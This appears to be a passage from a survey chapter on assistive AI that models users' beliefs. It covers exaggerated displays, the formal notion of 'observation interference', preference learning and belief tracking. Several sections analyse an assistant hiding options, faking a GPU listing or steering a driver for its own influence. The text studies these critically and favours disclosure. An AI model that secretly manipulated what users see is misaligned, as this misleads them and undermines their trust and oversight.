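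A robot can also use a model of someone's beliefs to pursue its own goals rather than to make those beliefs accurate. In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026), a robot shares a road with a human driver over many rounds, tracks her beliefs and acts to shape them. Like assistive state estimation, the method predicts how an observation will change a belief. The driver made significantly less progress along her lane when the robot optimised for influence than when it did not.

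### Does a helpful false display deceive?

Even if the exaggerated dial helps the pilot, it shows her something the assistant has good reason to think is false. As an argument, the objection runs:

1. The dial shows 20 degrees when the assistant's best estimate is 10.
2. The dial helps only if the pilot takes it for an ordinary dial.
3. Leading someone to take a false reading for an ordinary one is deceiving her.
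4. Deceiving someone wrongs her unless she has agreed to it, even if she benefits.
5. So an assistant that exaggerates the tilt without her agreement wrongs her.

The first premise doesn't apply to every use of the method. The digits and the navigation guide involved no false statements, because the assistant only chose which true row or object to show. In the driving game, the assistant drew its best estimate of the car's position, which was less misleading than the genuine video because the video was out of date. The objection applies most clearly to the lander, where the evidence of a benefit is weakest.

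A defender of the dial can reject the third premise on the grounds that we usually object to deception because it leaves someone with a false belief, and this pilot ends up with a true one. An accurate dial would have left her wrongly believing 5 degrees.

But the pilot still falsely believes that the dial would show the same tilt to anyone who looked at it. A colleague looking at her screen will see 20 degrees and wonder why she isn't alarmed, and if she compares the dial with a second, accurate instrument, one of them will seem broken. She also can't tell when the assistant's estimate is wrong, because the reading that might have revealed the error is no longer on the screen. "Accurate" in this method means close to the assistant's belief, which may be wrong if its sensors or model are inaccurate.

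This defence also depends on the belief being accurate, which nobody has shown for the human pilots. If they saw the tilt correctly but reacted slowly, the exaggerated dial improved their flying by making them believe something false.

Some designers would accept deceiving users to help them. Adar, Tan and Teevan (2013), in *Benevolent Deception in Human Computer Interaction*, define *benevolent deception* as deception meant to benefit the user as well as the developer. They argue that researchers concentrated on stamping out malicious deception and ignored cases where deception helps. Adar collected hundreds of examples, according to Pacific Standard's *How Should We Program Computers to Deceive?* An early electronic telephone exchange connected misrouted calls to a wrong number, and most callers assumed they had misdialled. Some lift buttons do nothing except give impatient people a sense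 of control.

Unlike the tilt dial, these examples work by leaving the user with a false belief about what is happening. A rehabilitation robot that understates a patient's effort to get her to push harder does the same. *Effects of Visual Feedback Distortion for the Elderly and the Motor-Impaired* (Brewer, Klatzky and Matsuoka, 2004) found that a distorted display led elderly participants to increase their force by 72.5%, and one person with a motor impairment by 97.7%. The display can also largely determine how hard the exercise feels. *Perceptual Limits for a Robotic Rehabilitation Environment Using Visual Feedback Distortion* (Brewer, Fagan and colleagues, 2005) found that what a participant saw accounted for 99% of the variation in her ratings of effort, even when the display was distorted.

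One way to tell the two kinds of display apart is to ask what the designer would show a user who perceives correctly. Assistive state estimation would show her the true reading, because that already gives her the right belief. The rehabilitation robot would still understate her effort, because its purpose is to change what she does. The same test applies to a car that shows drivers a higher speed than their actual one, a possibility raised in Vice's *If My Smartphone Was Really That Smart It Would Lie To Me*. If the designer would keep the higher reading for a driver who judges speed perfectly, that reading isn't meant to correct her perception.

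*Computationally Mediated Pro-Social Deception* (Van Kleek, Murray-Rust and colleagues, 2016) uses a broad definition of deception that includes selective disclosure as well as false information. If every selection counted as deception, a phone guide that can name only one object would deceive its user each time it spoke, and the fourth premise would be very hard to believe. The objection is more convincing if it is limited to false readings that the user assumes are accurate.

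### Consent, disclosure and a way to switch it off

The fourth premise makes an exception for deception the user has agreed to. Adar makes a similar distinction in the interview with Vice. He thinks it is probably acceptable for a phone to mislead someone about travel times if she has decided she wants to be punctual, but questionable if a company has decided this for her. He also sees that agreeing creates a difficulty, because then "you know that you're being lied to". Some people may be able to go along with it anyway.

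In rehabilitation, distortion in the feedback has to be imperceptible, or patients may dismiss the feedback as unreliable, according to Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Feedback Distortion for Rehabilitation*. A patient could agree beforehand to distorted feedback in some sessions, but the display loses its effect if she can tell which ones.

The pilot's case is more hopeful. The dial can help her without giving her a false belief about the lander, so the second premise is too strong. She can know that the dial is adjusted and still benefit, as long as she keeps reading it the way she always has. People who wear glasses know that the lenses bend light, but they don't try to compensate for it. The pilot might halve the reading, so the assistant should tell her about both the exaggeration and the bias that it corrects. A label could read "adjusted to how you see tilt; steer by what it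 looks like". It would be easy to test whether pilots can follow that advice, but none of the four studies did.

If the pilot can switch the adjustment off, her agreement means more because she can withdraw it at any time. A colleague who takes over the controls could also see the true tilt. She can only use the switch if she knows the adjustment exists, so she still has to be told about it. But each time she switches between the two dials, she sees how large the exaggeration is, which makes her more tempted to compensate for it. A designer could reduce that temptation by letting her change the setting only between flights, but she would then be stuck with a bad adjustment until she landed.

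Often, the assistant could avoid showing a false reading. When car makers fit mirrors that make other cars look further away, they engrave a warning on the glass and leave the image as it is. For the pilot, the assistant could keep the dial accurate and add a light that comes on at 8 degrees of tilt. In the terms of the method, this means limiting Ω to true displays and choosing the best of them. A light conveys less than a corrected dial and takes some attention. But it means the same thing to pilots with and without the bias, and no pilot will end up correcting for a bias that the display has already corrected.

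## When an assistant that shares the user's goals should hide something

The pilot's dial showed a false reading because she misread true ones. Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant with the same goals as its user can have a reason to hide something from her even when she has no such bias and nothing limits her attention or the space on the screen. The assistant may know something that it has no way to tell her, it may need to find out what she prefers, or she may choose badly between options that are close in value.

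### What counts as interference

An assistant's action â is *observation interference* if the assistant could have taken another action a that had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but gave the user a strictly more informative observation. In symbols, for every action aᵁ that she might take at the same time,

Oᵁ(· | s, aᵁ, â) is a garbling of Oᵁ(· | s, aᵁ, a), and not the other way round.

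The other effects have to match because an assistant sometimes leaves out information for the sake of something more urgent. A coding agent that doesn't write a log because the disk is nearly full isn't interfering, since the log would have used up the remaining space.

In the main example of Emmons and colleagues, a user wants to install CUDA, a package for running programs on graphics cards. Of its ten versions, only some are available, and only some work with the rest of her system. She sees a list of the available versions but can't tell which ones will work. The assistant knows, but it can only remove lines from her list. A working installation is worth 1 and anything else 0. The assistant can edit the list in 1,024 ways, and all of them except removing nothing are interference.

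In the formal model of the example, at least one available version works, and every combination that meets this condition is equally likely. If she sees the full list, she can only pick an available version at random, which works about 53% of the time. If the assistant removes the incompatible versions, any version she picks will work. Every optimal policy pair in this game therefore includes interference.

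The definition of interference is narrower than the everyday idea of hiding something. When the phone guide said "Plant, left" instead of "Table, right", it kept back the fact its user needed, but this doesn't count as interference because neither message is a garbling of the other. The definition doesn't take into account what she already knows. Emmons and colleagues give a similar case, in which an assistant shows a user her Linux version, which she knows, when it could have shown her something new. They call this a minor defect in the definition because none of their results depend on it. It matters more to a designer, because an assistant with limited space usually withholds one fact by showing another.

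### The same act under a known rule

Removing versions from the list can give the user information that the full list doesn't contain. If she knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions, she can infer that every version left will work. Without that knowledge, she only loses information, because she no longer learns whether a removed version is available.

Emmons and colleagues therefore add a second definition, which compares rules for choosing what to show, whereas the first compared single displays. A policy interferes *at the policy level* if the assistant could have followed another policy at that step that had the same effects on the world and the same reward but gave a strictly more informative signal to a user who knows the policy.

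They also describe a user whose thermometer shows a random number below zero when it is cold and above zero when it is warm. The assistant has better evidence about the temperature and can overwrite the reading. Each overwrite is interference, because a fixed number carries no information about the weather. But if the assistant always writes its best estimate, and the user knows this, she can be better informed than before.

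Doing nothing can also be interference at the policy level. For example, if the assistant that tried a locked door had walked past it instead, its user would not have learned that the door was locked.

### When the assistant knows something it cannot say

An assistant with no private information never needs to interfere. Emmons and colleagues prove that every game of this kind has an optimal policy pair in which the assistant never interferes and the user can take what she sees at face value. For example, such an assistant can turn error logging back on without doing any worse.

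The proof uses the same imitation argument as the earlier theorems on garbling. It replaces each interfering action in an optimal pair with its more informative equivalent, and the user adds the missing noise herself. To do this, she must know when and how the assistant would have interfered. She can work this out if she can infer everything the assistant has seen.

That step fails for the version list. A user with the full list would have to cross out the incompatible versions to imitate the filter, but only the assistant knows which ones those are.

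The assistant again has no need to interfere if it has a free channel with enough capacity to send her everything it observes. She then knows as much as it does, and the rest of the proof holds. The version list requires much less capacity, because the assistant only needs to name one of ten versions. That example depends on an assistant that can delete lines from a list but can't add a word to it, which is true of some automatic filters but not of a chat assistant. Emmons and colleagues still expect interference to matter in practice, because real messages are neither free nor always understood.

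At the policy level, the result holds for every partially observable assistance game, with or without a channel. There is always an optimal pair in which the assistant's policy doesn't interfere. The proof builds this pair one step at a time:

1. Fix what both parties have done so far, and collect all the policies for the next step that belong to some optimal pair.
2. From these, pick the policy that leaves the user with the least uncertainty about the state on average, measured by entropy.
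3. Suppose that some other policy had the same effects but were strictly more informative. She could add noise to its signal and act as before, so it would belong to an optimal pair too.
4. It would also leave her with less uncertainty than the policy picked in step 2, which is impossible.

There may be infinitely many policies, so the proof must also rule out an endless series in which each policy is more informative than the last. It does this by showing that the uncertainty in step 2 reaches a minimum.

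The result is weaker than it sounds, because the most informative policy may rely on a code that the user would have to know. Under Emmons and colleagues' own definition, the filter on the version list narrowly interferes at the policy level, although they say it does not. At least one version always works, so the filtered list is never empty, and the assistant could use an empty list as a signal. It could follow the filter except when version 1 is the only compatible one, and then remove every line. A user who knew this would learn everything she would from the filter, and sometimes a little more. A naive reader would see an empty list and conclude that there was nothing to install. So a policy that avoids interference in this sense can be worse for a real user than one that interferes.

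### Learning what she wants from what she picks

The user has private information too, since only she knows her preferences. Suppose she is choosing between two machines on a computing cluster. She cares a lot about whether a machine is built around graphics processors (GPUs) or ordinary ones (CPUs), and a little about whether a CPU comes from AMD or Intel. The assistant doesn't know either preference, but it will later pick a machine for her by itself. This time, both options are CPU machines.

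Emmons and colleagues let the assistant alter the display so that one of them looks like a GPU machine. She then picks the type she prefers, and the assistant learns which type to choose later. Her favourite brand is worth 1 to her now, and the right type of machine is worth 10 later. If the assistant starts out thinking that each preference is equally likely, the average rewards are:

| What happens | Her choice now | The assistant's choice later | Total |
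|---|---|---|---|
| Honest display, and she picks her favourite brand | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| One machine is made to look like a GPU machine | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| Honest display, and she picks by a code | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| Honest display, and she also states her preference | 1 | 10 | 11 |

The code in the third row would be something like "the left-hand machine means I prefer GPUs". This example doesn't contradict the theorem about assistants with no private information, because an optimal pair without interference does exist. But that pair needs a user who ignores which machine she would rather have today and uses her choice as a message, which Emmons and colleagues consider implausible. If she picks the machine she likes best, the assistant can match that result only by altering the display.

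They prove that with free channels in both directions, there is an optimal pair in which the assistant doesn't interfere at either level and the user behaves naturally. Her channel lets her state her preferences, and the assistant's channel lets it share its private information. The table also shows that asking her a question beats altering the display as long as answering takes her less than 0.5 units of effort.

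Emmons and colleagues accept that an assistant with only one decision to make should ask the user what she prefers. They have in mind an assistant with many decisions, where asking each time would be a nuisance. But in their model the user's preferences never change, so one answer would serve for every later decision between the two types. The argument works better for an assistant that has to learn hundreds of separate preferences. Even then, the assistant could often wait until the user faces a real choice that would reveal the preference.

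### A user who makes mistakes

The third reason to interfere needs no private information on either side. A *Boltzmann-rational user* picks better options more often than worse ones, but makes more mistakes when options are close in value. She chooses action a with probability

P(a) = exp(β rₐ) / Σ_b exp(β r_b),

where rₐ is the reward she expects from a, and the sum runs over all her options. With β = 0, she picks at random. As β grows, she approaches a user who never errs. When there are two options and one is worth d more, she picks it with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−βd)).

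Economists call this model *quantal response*. Feng, Ho and Tang (2022), in *Rationality-Robust Information Design*, describe it as adding random noise to each option's value and letting the person pick the option with the highest total. The noise can represent influences on her that the designer hasn't modelled, or differences between the people who might be choosing.

The example of the manual page and the short summary uses this model. A user must run a command with one of two flags. The worse flag is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7, with equal chances. If she reads the summary and not the manual, she expects the better flag to be worth 4. With β = 1, her average reward is

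manual: ½ · 7/(1 + e⁻⁷) + ½ · 1/(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 3.86

summary: 4/(1 + e⁻⁴) ≈ 3.93.

With the manual, she almost never gets the important choice wrong, but on the unimportant one, where the flags differ by only 1, she picks the worse flag 27% of the time. With the summary, she picks the worse flag 1.8% of the time on both choices. She loses more on the important choice with the summary, but she saves twice that extra loss on the unimportant one.

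The imitation argument fails here because the user can't ignore what she has read. A perfect reasoner given the manual could ignore the sizes of the differences and act as if she had seen only the summary. But in this model, learning that the difference between the flags is small makes the user careless, even though she still knows which flag is better.

The advantage of the summary depends on β.

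| β | She picks the better flag when it is worth 1 | Average reward with manual | Average reward with summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 56% | 3.26 | 2.92 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 3.71 | 3.52 |
| 1 | 73% | 3.86 | 3.93 |
| 2 | 88% | 3.94 | 4.00 |

When β is below about 0.77, the manual is better. The most error-prone users benefit from the most detail because, although they make many mistakes whatever they read, the manual steers them away from the worst ones. Emmons and colleagues prove that showing the details is better for any single decision if β is small enough. For large enough β, withholding them is better, provided that the hidden details never change which option is best. (The inequality printed in that second proposition is reversed, but their text and proof agree on this result.) They also prove that for every β there is some game in which the assistant has to interfere, because multiplying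 all the rewards by a number has the same effect as multiplying β by that number.

An assistant that doesn't know β should probably show the manual in this example. The manual earns at most about 2% less than the summary, while the summary can earn about 10% less than the manual. Feng and colleagues find that when a sender doesn't know β and its payoff depends on the state, no way of informing the receiver guarantees a fixed share of what the sender could earn by knowing β. But their sender wants the receiver to act whether or not it is good for her, so the result doesn't carry over to an assistant that shares her goals.

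The formula also doesn't explain why she errs. Emmons and colleagues suggest that the manual is more complicated and so easier to misinterpret, but the calculation doesn't include the length of the page. She may instead be saving effort. Bloedel and Segal's inattentive user makes errors of exactly this form, and would match β = 1 if each bit of information took 0.69 units of effort. She would then use 0.40 units on the manual and 0.60 on the summary, because the summary makes every choice look fairly important. Subtracting this effort leaves 3.46 for the manual and 3.33 for the summary, so an assistant that counts her effort should show her the manual. If the same mistakes came from confusion, it should show her the summary.

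### Choosing among five products

To see how these reasons combine, Emmons and colleagues simulated a user choosing one of five products. Each product has two ratings, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and is worth their sum. The user sees only the first rating. The assistant sees the second rating for some products, and it can hide products but not describe them. The user then chooses among the visible products based only on the first rating, with Boltzmann errors.

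The assistant hides a fixed number of products, from none to four. Its best rule is to hide those with the lowest second rating, counting each rating it hasn't seen as 0.5. The researchers ran 30,000 trials for each setting. In one set of runs, the assistant saw two of the second ratings and the researchers varied β from 0.01 to 100. In the other, they varied the number of second ratings it saw from none to five.

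When the user chose almost at random, the assistant did best to hide four products and so make the choice for her, even though it knew less about the products than she did. With a more reliable user, hiding a product also removed a rating that she could have used well. Hiding anything lowered the reward when the assistant had no private ratings, and the best number of products to hide rose with the number of ratings it had.

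For a user who picks completely at random and one who never errs, one can work out the average rewards exactly.

| Products hidden | Random user, assistant sees 2 ratings | Perfect user, assistant sees 0 | Perfect user, assistant sees 2 | Perfect user, assistant sees 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.30 | 1.35 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.17 | 1.29 | 1.42 |
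| 4 | 1.21 | 1.00 | 1.21 | 1.33 |

For a perfect user, the gains from hiding products are small. An assistant that has two of the five ratings should hide one product, which raises her average from 1.33 to 1.35. An assistant that has all five can raise her average to 1.42. If it could show her those ratings, she would average 1.48, so hiding products achieves a little over half of that gain.

Having to hide a fixed number of products also limits the assistant. If both ratings it has seen are high, it still has to hide something, and it picks a product it knows nothing about. An assistant that could decide case by case how many to hide would do at least as well.

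### Users who do not know the policy

Emmons and colleagues use the term "interference" rather than "deception" because, in their model, a user who knows the assistant's policy can keep calibrated beliefs while it interferes, although the interference can leave her less certain. For each possible state, she works out what the assistant would have seen, what it would then have done and what she would have observed as a result. She then applies Bayes' rule to what she did observe.

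The filtered version list omits any version that is available but incompatible, unavailable but compatible, or unavailable and incompatible. These three cases are equally likely in the formal example, so a user who knows about the filter gives each missing version a one-in-three chance of being available, which is right on average.

A naive reader assumes the list is complete, so she is sure that every missing version is unavailable. She is wrong a third of the time, but she still installs a version that works, because everything on the list works. Her false belief will matter later if, for example, she tells a colleague with a different system that the version he needs has been withdrawn.

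Emmons and colleagues present it as a strength of the version list that the user can act as if there were no interference. This is in tension with the calibration result, which covers only a user who takes the interference into account. If a user believes that nothing is missing, the paper gives no reason not to call the interference deception. She is in one way worse off than the pilot, because the exaggerated dial was meant to leave the pilot with a true belief about the tilt.

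The altered display on the cluster is harder to defend, because it describes a machine that doesn't exist. An informed user could accept it. If the four cases in the formal example (two with a real GPU machine, two without) are equally likely, she knows that an offered GPU machine is real half the time, which is enough reason to pick it if she prefers a GPU. An uninformed user will think she has booked a GPU machine, and when her job runs slowly, she may stop trusting the display altogether.

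A user who doesn't know the policy could still rely on calibrated probabilities over the possible policies. Suppose there are only two versions, she sees one of them on the list, and she thinks the assistant is equally likely to filter or to show everything. She should put the chance that the other version is available at one in five. This is calibrated if half of the assistants she might be using filter. Few users could estimate that proportion for a real product.

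Updates make it harder still. If the assistant's policy changes between uses, the calibration result requires her to know both the starting policy and the rule for changing it. Developers who retrain an assistant often can't predict in detail how its behaviour will change, so they couldn't tell her that rule. She would also have to use what she knows. Many people in Enke's experiment understood exactly how the computer picked the numbers on their screen and still ignored the ones it had left out.

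### From optimal pairs to real assistants

Most of these theorems establish that some optimal pair without interference exists, but they don't guarantee that a given user will act as that pair requires. If she follows her own habits instead, the designer needs the assistant's best response to those habits, which may well include interference, as it did on the cluster.

Learning a good pair of strategies together is a separate problem. In the method of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, the user's side computes a plan for both parties from her past preferences and rarely changes it, while the assistant adapts to her by trial and error. This division of labour is sensible because people change their habits slowly, but the method's guarantee requires the user to run an optimisation that no real user will run.

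*Scalably Solving Assistance Games* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the house-building assistant in Minecraft, notes that researchers had previously explored assistance games only in simple settings. Its method handles a far larger game, but the player and the assistant in that game see the same world. Emmons and colleagues argue that their own results are still useful where nobody can compute an optimal policy, because deciding whether to hide something can be easy even when the rest of the task is hard. For example, checking whether a CUDA version will work may take a lot of analysis, but once the assistant knows that it won't, the case for hiding it from the user is simple.

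Better communication is usually the first thing to try, but *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* finds that limited communication can make an assistant defer to the user less, even when both act optimally.

Emmons and colleagues also suggest that future systems could disclose when they interfere and let the user override it. In the version list, a line such as "4 incompatible versions hidden (show all)" would do both, and a naive reader would no longer think that the missing versions had been withdrawn. Greying out the incompatible versions instead of hiding them would be better still, because the user could see which versions are available and which ones work without knowing a rule. The assistant in the example interferes only because the model gives it no such option.

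Emmons and colleagues ran no trials with people, which they leave to future work. The closest evidence comes from two experiments on greyed-out options, although neither tests their theory. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) had 1,600 people fight a simulated forest fire by putting out one burning square at a time. An AI system rated the squares, and players could select only those it rated close to its own first choice. The other burning squares stayed on the screen but were faded. At the best setting, players did about 30% better than people playing without help, and about 2% better than the AI playing alone. The researchers picked that setting from dozens they had tried, so luck may account for part of the small lead over the AI, but it is much less likely to explain the large gain over unaided players.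 That gain shows that an assistant can help people make better decisions by narrowing their choices, without hiding that it has done so.

Narrowing a user's options too far has a drawback that the models leave out. In *Give Me a Choice*, Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024) asked 274 people to oversee a delivery drone through ten emergencies. Everyone saw six possible actions but, depending on their group, could select six, four, two or one of them, always including the correct one. People with one option necessarily made the right decision every time, but they felt less autonomous and found the work less meaningful than people with two or more. The difference grew during the session. If a user cares about autonomy and meaningful work, the reward she shares with the assistant should include them, but in the version list she gets 1 for a working installation and nothing else counts. For that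 list, the finding supports greying out only the versions that won't work and letting her choose among the rest, even though naming a single version would also get her a working installation.

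## Keeping track of what the user believes and can judge

Installing a package takes one choice, but most tasks take several, and what the assistant shows at each step changes what is worth showing next. The phone guide's user learns something from "table, right" only the first time she hears it, and the words no longer matter after she has passed the table. A description of the whole room might help before she sets off, but she can't check it while she is walking. The assistant therefore has to estimate what she already believes, what she is about to do and what she can judge, none of which it can observe directly.

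### Choosing what to report, and when

*Learning What Information to Give in Partially Observed Domains* (Chitnis, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, 2018) considers a robot searching a disaster site that its operator cannot see. The search is the robot's priority, but at each step it may also send her one fact, along with the probability it assigns to that fact. She scores the message by how much it interests her.

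The robot keeps track of two beliefs, its own about the site and hers. It can calculate hers exactly, because the model assumes that it knows what she believed at the start, how she updates, and that she learns only from its messages. Her uncertainty is a *weighted entropy*,

S_w(p) = −Σᵢ wᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability she gives to possibility i and wᵢ is how much she cares about it. The score for a message depends on how far it lowers S_w.

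In one of their examples, an object is equally likely to be any of four types, called here a victim, a radio, a chair and a crate, with weights 10, 5, 1 and 1. The robot first finds that the object is not a chair. Reporting this would lower her uncertainty by only 0.03, from 5.89 to 5.86, and she penalises messages that lower it by less than 1, so the robot doesn't report it. Next it rules out a victim, and reporting that would lower her uncertainty by 3.3. Finally, it identifies the object as a radio, and reporting that would remove the remaining 2.6.

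Whether the robot should report "no victim" at once or wait a step depends on how she likes to receive news. If her score is the logarithm of the reduction, two messages give 2.15 and a single message at the end gives 1.77, so the robot sends both. If her score is the square of the reduction, two messages give about 18 and one gives about 35, so the robot waits and sends a single message.

A fact can also gain value during the search. "Not a chair" is worth 0.03 at the start, but 0.48 once she knows there is no victim, because fewer possibilities are left.

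To plan its messages, the robot goes through four steps:

1. It plans the search alone. The operator can't affect the site, so her beliefs make no difference to the best search.
2. It predicts what it will believe at each step if every observation turns out in the most likely way.
3. For each step, it works out what she would believe after each possible message, and how she would score it.
4. It picks the sequence of messages with the highest total score, and plans again whenever an observation differs from its prediction.

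The robot can also learn the operator's weights. At first it sends random facts and records her scores, and a small neural network learns to predict the scores from the change in her belief. Over about 20 practice searches, the robot comes to rely on the network. When Chitnis and colleagues changed the operator's interests partway through, the robot adapted after another period of experimenting. However, the operator was simulated, and a real one would have to score many uninteresting messages during a rescue.

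The formula can also lead the robot to assign a negative value to a true and useful fact. If the victim's weight were 20, learning that the object is not a chair would raise the operator's weighted entropy by 0.16, because a victim would become more likely and the formula would count that as more uncertainty about what the operator cares about most. The weights describe what interests her, but the model leaves out what she will do with the information.

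### Planning around what the user will do next

*Planning for Proactive Assistance in Environments with Partial Observability* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2021) assumes that the assistant knows the user's goal and how she plans. In the paper's main example, she needs a medkit but doesn't know which of five rooms it is in. A robot knows where it is and is already taking a fire extinguisher to room E. The robot puts the medkit in its wagon, shows her what the wagon contains, and leaves the wagon in room E. If it didn't show her the contents, she would still search every room, and its help would be wasted.

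Her belief in this model is the set of states she can't rule out. The robot tries out sequences of its own actions and works out what she would believe after each. It then computes the plan she would make, which has to succeed in every state she still considers possible. It keeps only the sequences that make her plan cheaper than working alone, and among those it minimises

αk + (1 − α)C,

where k is the number of steps the robot takes while she waits, C is the cost of her own part, and α sets how much her waiting counts. In one simulated search, finding the medkit alone would cost her 15. With α at 0.2, her part falls to 3, in a joint plan of 14 steps. With α at 0.8, her part costs 5, but the whole plan takes only 8 steps.

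The robot can reduce her effort by revealing facts or by hiding complications. Kulkarni and colleagues tested this in two online studies. Each participant saw two illustrated scenarios that differed only in whether the robot showed the contents of the wagon (first study) or announced that four of the rooms were empty (second study). Participants rated ease from 1 (very hard) to 7 (very easy).

| | Study 1, robot silent | Study 1, robot informs | Study 2, robot silent | Study 2, robot informs |
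|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised that the robot was helping | 6 of 31 | 25 of 31 | 6 of 27 | 24 of 27 |
| Ease of the task | 3.22 | 5.96 | 2.74 | 5.55 |
| Ease of making a plan | 3.45 | 6.06 | 3.55 | 5.85 |

These are large differences for one added message, although participants only imagined doing the task. The studies provide much less evidence about hiding. Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that revealing and hiding together reduce the user's load, but the robot hid the same things in both versions of each scenario, so the studies tested only the effect of telling her something.

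The second scenario also shows how hiding can go wrong. The user's goal is to find all the medkits on the floor, and there are two. The robot leaves one in room E and takes the other away. Her search becomes easy partly because there is less to find, and she gets no sign that a second medkit existed. If she needed two, her task fails because the robot removed one.

An assistant that corrected every false belief would soon use up the user's attention. *Robust Planning for Human-Robot Joint Tasks* (2022) has the robot correct a belief only if the error would change the effect of an action or make the plan fail. The robot in *MindHelper* (2026) waits longer. In one example, a man wrongly believes he knows where an apple is. The robot stays silent until he has failed to find it, then fetches it from the refrigerator. This avoids needless interruptions, but the man makes a wasted trip first. *GOMA*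 (2024) lets the assistant ask questions as well as share information. It compares the pair's current plan with the one they would make if they shared all their information, and looks for the statement or question that would bring the two plans closest together.

### Proposals that are hard to judge

A programmer may turn down a good rewrite of her code because checking it would take all day, yet accept a smaller patch that she can read in a minute. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, call this aspect of a proposal its *evaluability*. In their model, she accepts with probability

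1 / (1 + exp(−κ[ΔV − ρ g(d)])).

ΔV is how much better off the proposal would leave her, and d is its distance from what she has now. The function g turns distance into difficulty, ρ is how strongly difficulty puts her off, and κ is how consistently she responds to the balance of benefit and difficulty. At first, the assistant doesn't know her preferences, ρ or κ.

Suppose a patch of size d is worth d to her and has difficulty d², with ρ = 0.5 and κ = 1. The last column gives the *Fisher information*, a measure of how much her answer reveals about ρ.

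| Size of patch | Chance she accepts | Information about ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 50% | 4.0 |
| 3 | 18% | 12.1 |
| 4 | 2% | 4.5 |

The assistant learns little from her answer to a small patch, which she would accept almost regardless of ρ, or to a very large one, which she would nearly always reject. It learns most from a patch of about size 3, which she will probably reject. Zhu and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, she is always more likely to reject than accept a proposal at the most informative distance. An assistant that aims only to get its next proposal accepted will therefore be slow to learn what she can judge.

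Their planner keeps a probability for each combination of preference, ρ and κ. For every possible first proposal, it calculates how those probabilities would change if she accepted or rejected it, and finds the best second proposal in each case. Its first proposal is the one with the highest expected value.

They tested it on two simulated tasks. In the first, a short corridor leads to four branches, and the user wants to reach the end of one of them within five proposals. The assistant may suggest any point, but distant points are harder for her to judge. In the second, the assistant can make two proposals. One goal is worth 5 to the user and the other is worth 4, and each has a trial point on the way to it. She will usually reject a trial point that leads to the wrong goal. Each figure is the share of 200 runs that ended at the goal she preferred.

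| Planner | Corridor | Two proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead, assumes a typical user | 20.0% | – |
| Looks one step ahead, learns about this user | 21.5% | 55.0% |
| Looks two steps ahead, ignores what her answer would teach it | 76.5% | 55.5% |
| Full method | 51.5% | 81.5% |
| Looks two steps ahead, already knows the user | 99.0% | 99.5% |

In the corridor, the one-step planners kept suggesting the far end of a branch, and the user almost always refused. The full method suggested nearer points first. This helped when distance strongly discouraged her (ρ = 0.30), but at ρ = 0.18 the method did no better than the one-step planners.

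The 76.5% figure, from the paper's appendix, weakens the case for the full method. Zhu and colleagues say that the user's real answers in the corridor already give the planner enough information, so anticipating them is partly redundant. Redundancy would explain equal results, but the full method did 25 percentage points worse. The corridor results still support taking difficulty into account and looking more than one step ahead.

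The second task is better evidence for planning to learn. The full method always began with a trial point and used the answer to choose a goal. It succeeded much more often, but the average value to the user rose only from 4.54 to 4.73, because the wrong goal was nearly as good as the right one. The simulations also count no loss when the user examines a proposal and rejects it, whereas a programmer who spends an hour reading a patch before rejecting it has lost that time. And the simulated users behave exactly as the planner's formula assumes, but real users would not.

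### A false belief or a different goal

When the programmer rejects a patch, she may dislike it or be unable to judge it. The planner can tell these explanations apart because its formula specifies how the difficulty of judging a patch grows with distance. Other actions provide less evidence for distinguishing them.

A visitor stands in a hallway with a café on the left and a library on the right. She wants one or the other with equal chance. Her map is correct with probability 0.7 and reversed with probability 0.3. She goes left. Either she wants the café and has a correct map, or she wants the library and has a reversed one, so the probability that she wants what is on the left is

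0.5 · 0.7 / (0.5 · 0.7 + 0.5 · 0.3) = 0.7.

Watching her longer doesn't help. If she keeps the same map and the same destination, she will go left every time under both explanations, so the probability stays at 0.7 after a hundred walks. If she picks a new destination at random each day, she will go left half the time whichever map she has, so the assistant learns nothing about the map.

The answer depends on the 0.3, which the assistant had to assume. If reversed maps were as common as correct ones, her turn to the left would be no evidence about her goal. If 90% of maps were reversed, it would suggest that she wanted the library. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues more generally that nobody can infer a person's reward from her behaviour without some assumption about how her reward leads to her behaviour.

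People's goals are hard to infer from their behavior even when they have no false beliefs. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that a user who is indifferent to everything could rationally do anything, so any behavior is consistent with indifference. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same problem in both economics and machine learning, where researchers separately developed methods for inferring preferences.

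Requests can be ambiguous. In an example from *BASIS* (2026), a programmer sees an error saying that a module can't be found. She concludes that the package is missing and asks the assistant to reinstall it. The package is installed, but she is working in the wrong software environment. Reinstalling it would do what she asked but leave the error in place. Her request combines a goal, getting the program to run, with a false belief about why it won't run.

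### Asking, waiting or testing

An assistant can find out which explanation is right by asking about the user's goal. The visitor would say yes to "Do you want to go left?" under both explanations, because she believes that her destination is on the left. Her answer to "Are you looking for the café or the library?" would distinguish between them. Asking the programmer to confirm that she wants the package reinstalled would not help, because she would say yes either way. Even a good question interrupts the user, and she may not have a ready answer if her goal is complicated.

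The assistant could instead wait until the goal becomes clear. If the visitor reaches the café and turns back, her map was probably reversed. The assistant learns this too late to help on this walk, but it can use it on later ones. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018), an assistant first watches a user do tasks with known goals and learns her mistaken beliefs about how objects move, such as underestimating inertia. It then uses those beliefs to infer her intentions on new tasks. This works only if she has the same mistaken beliefs in the new tasks as in the earlier ones.

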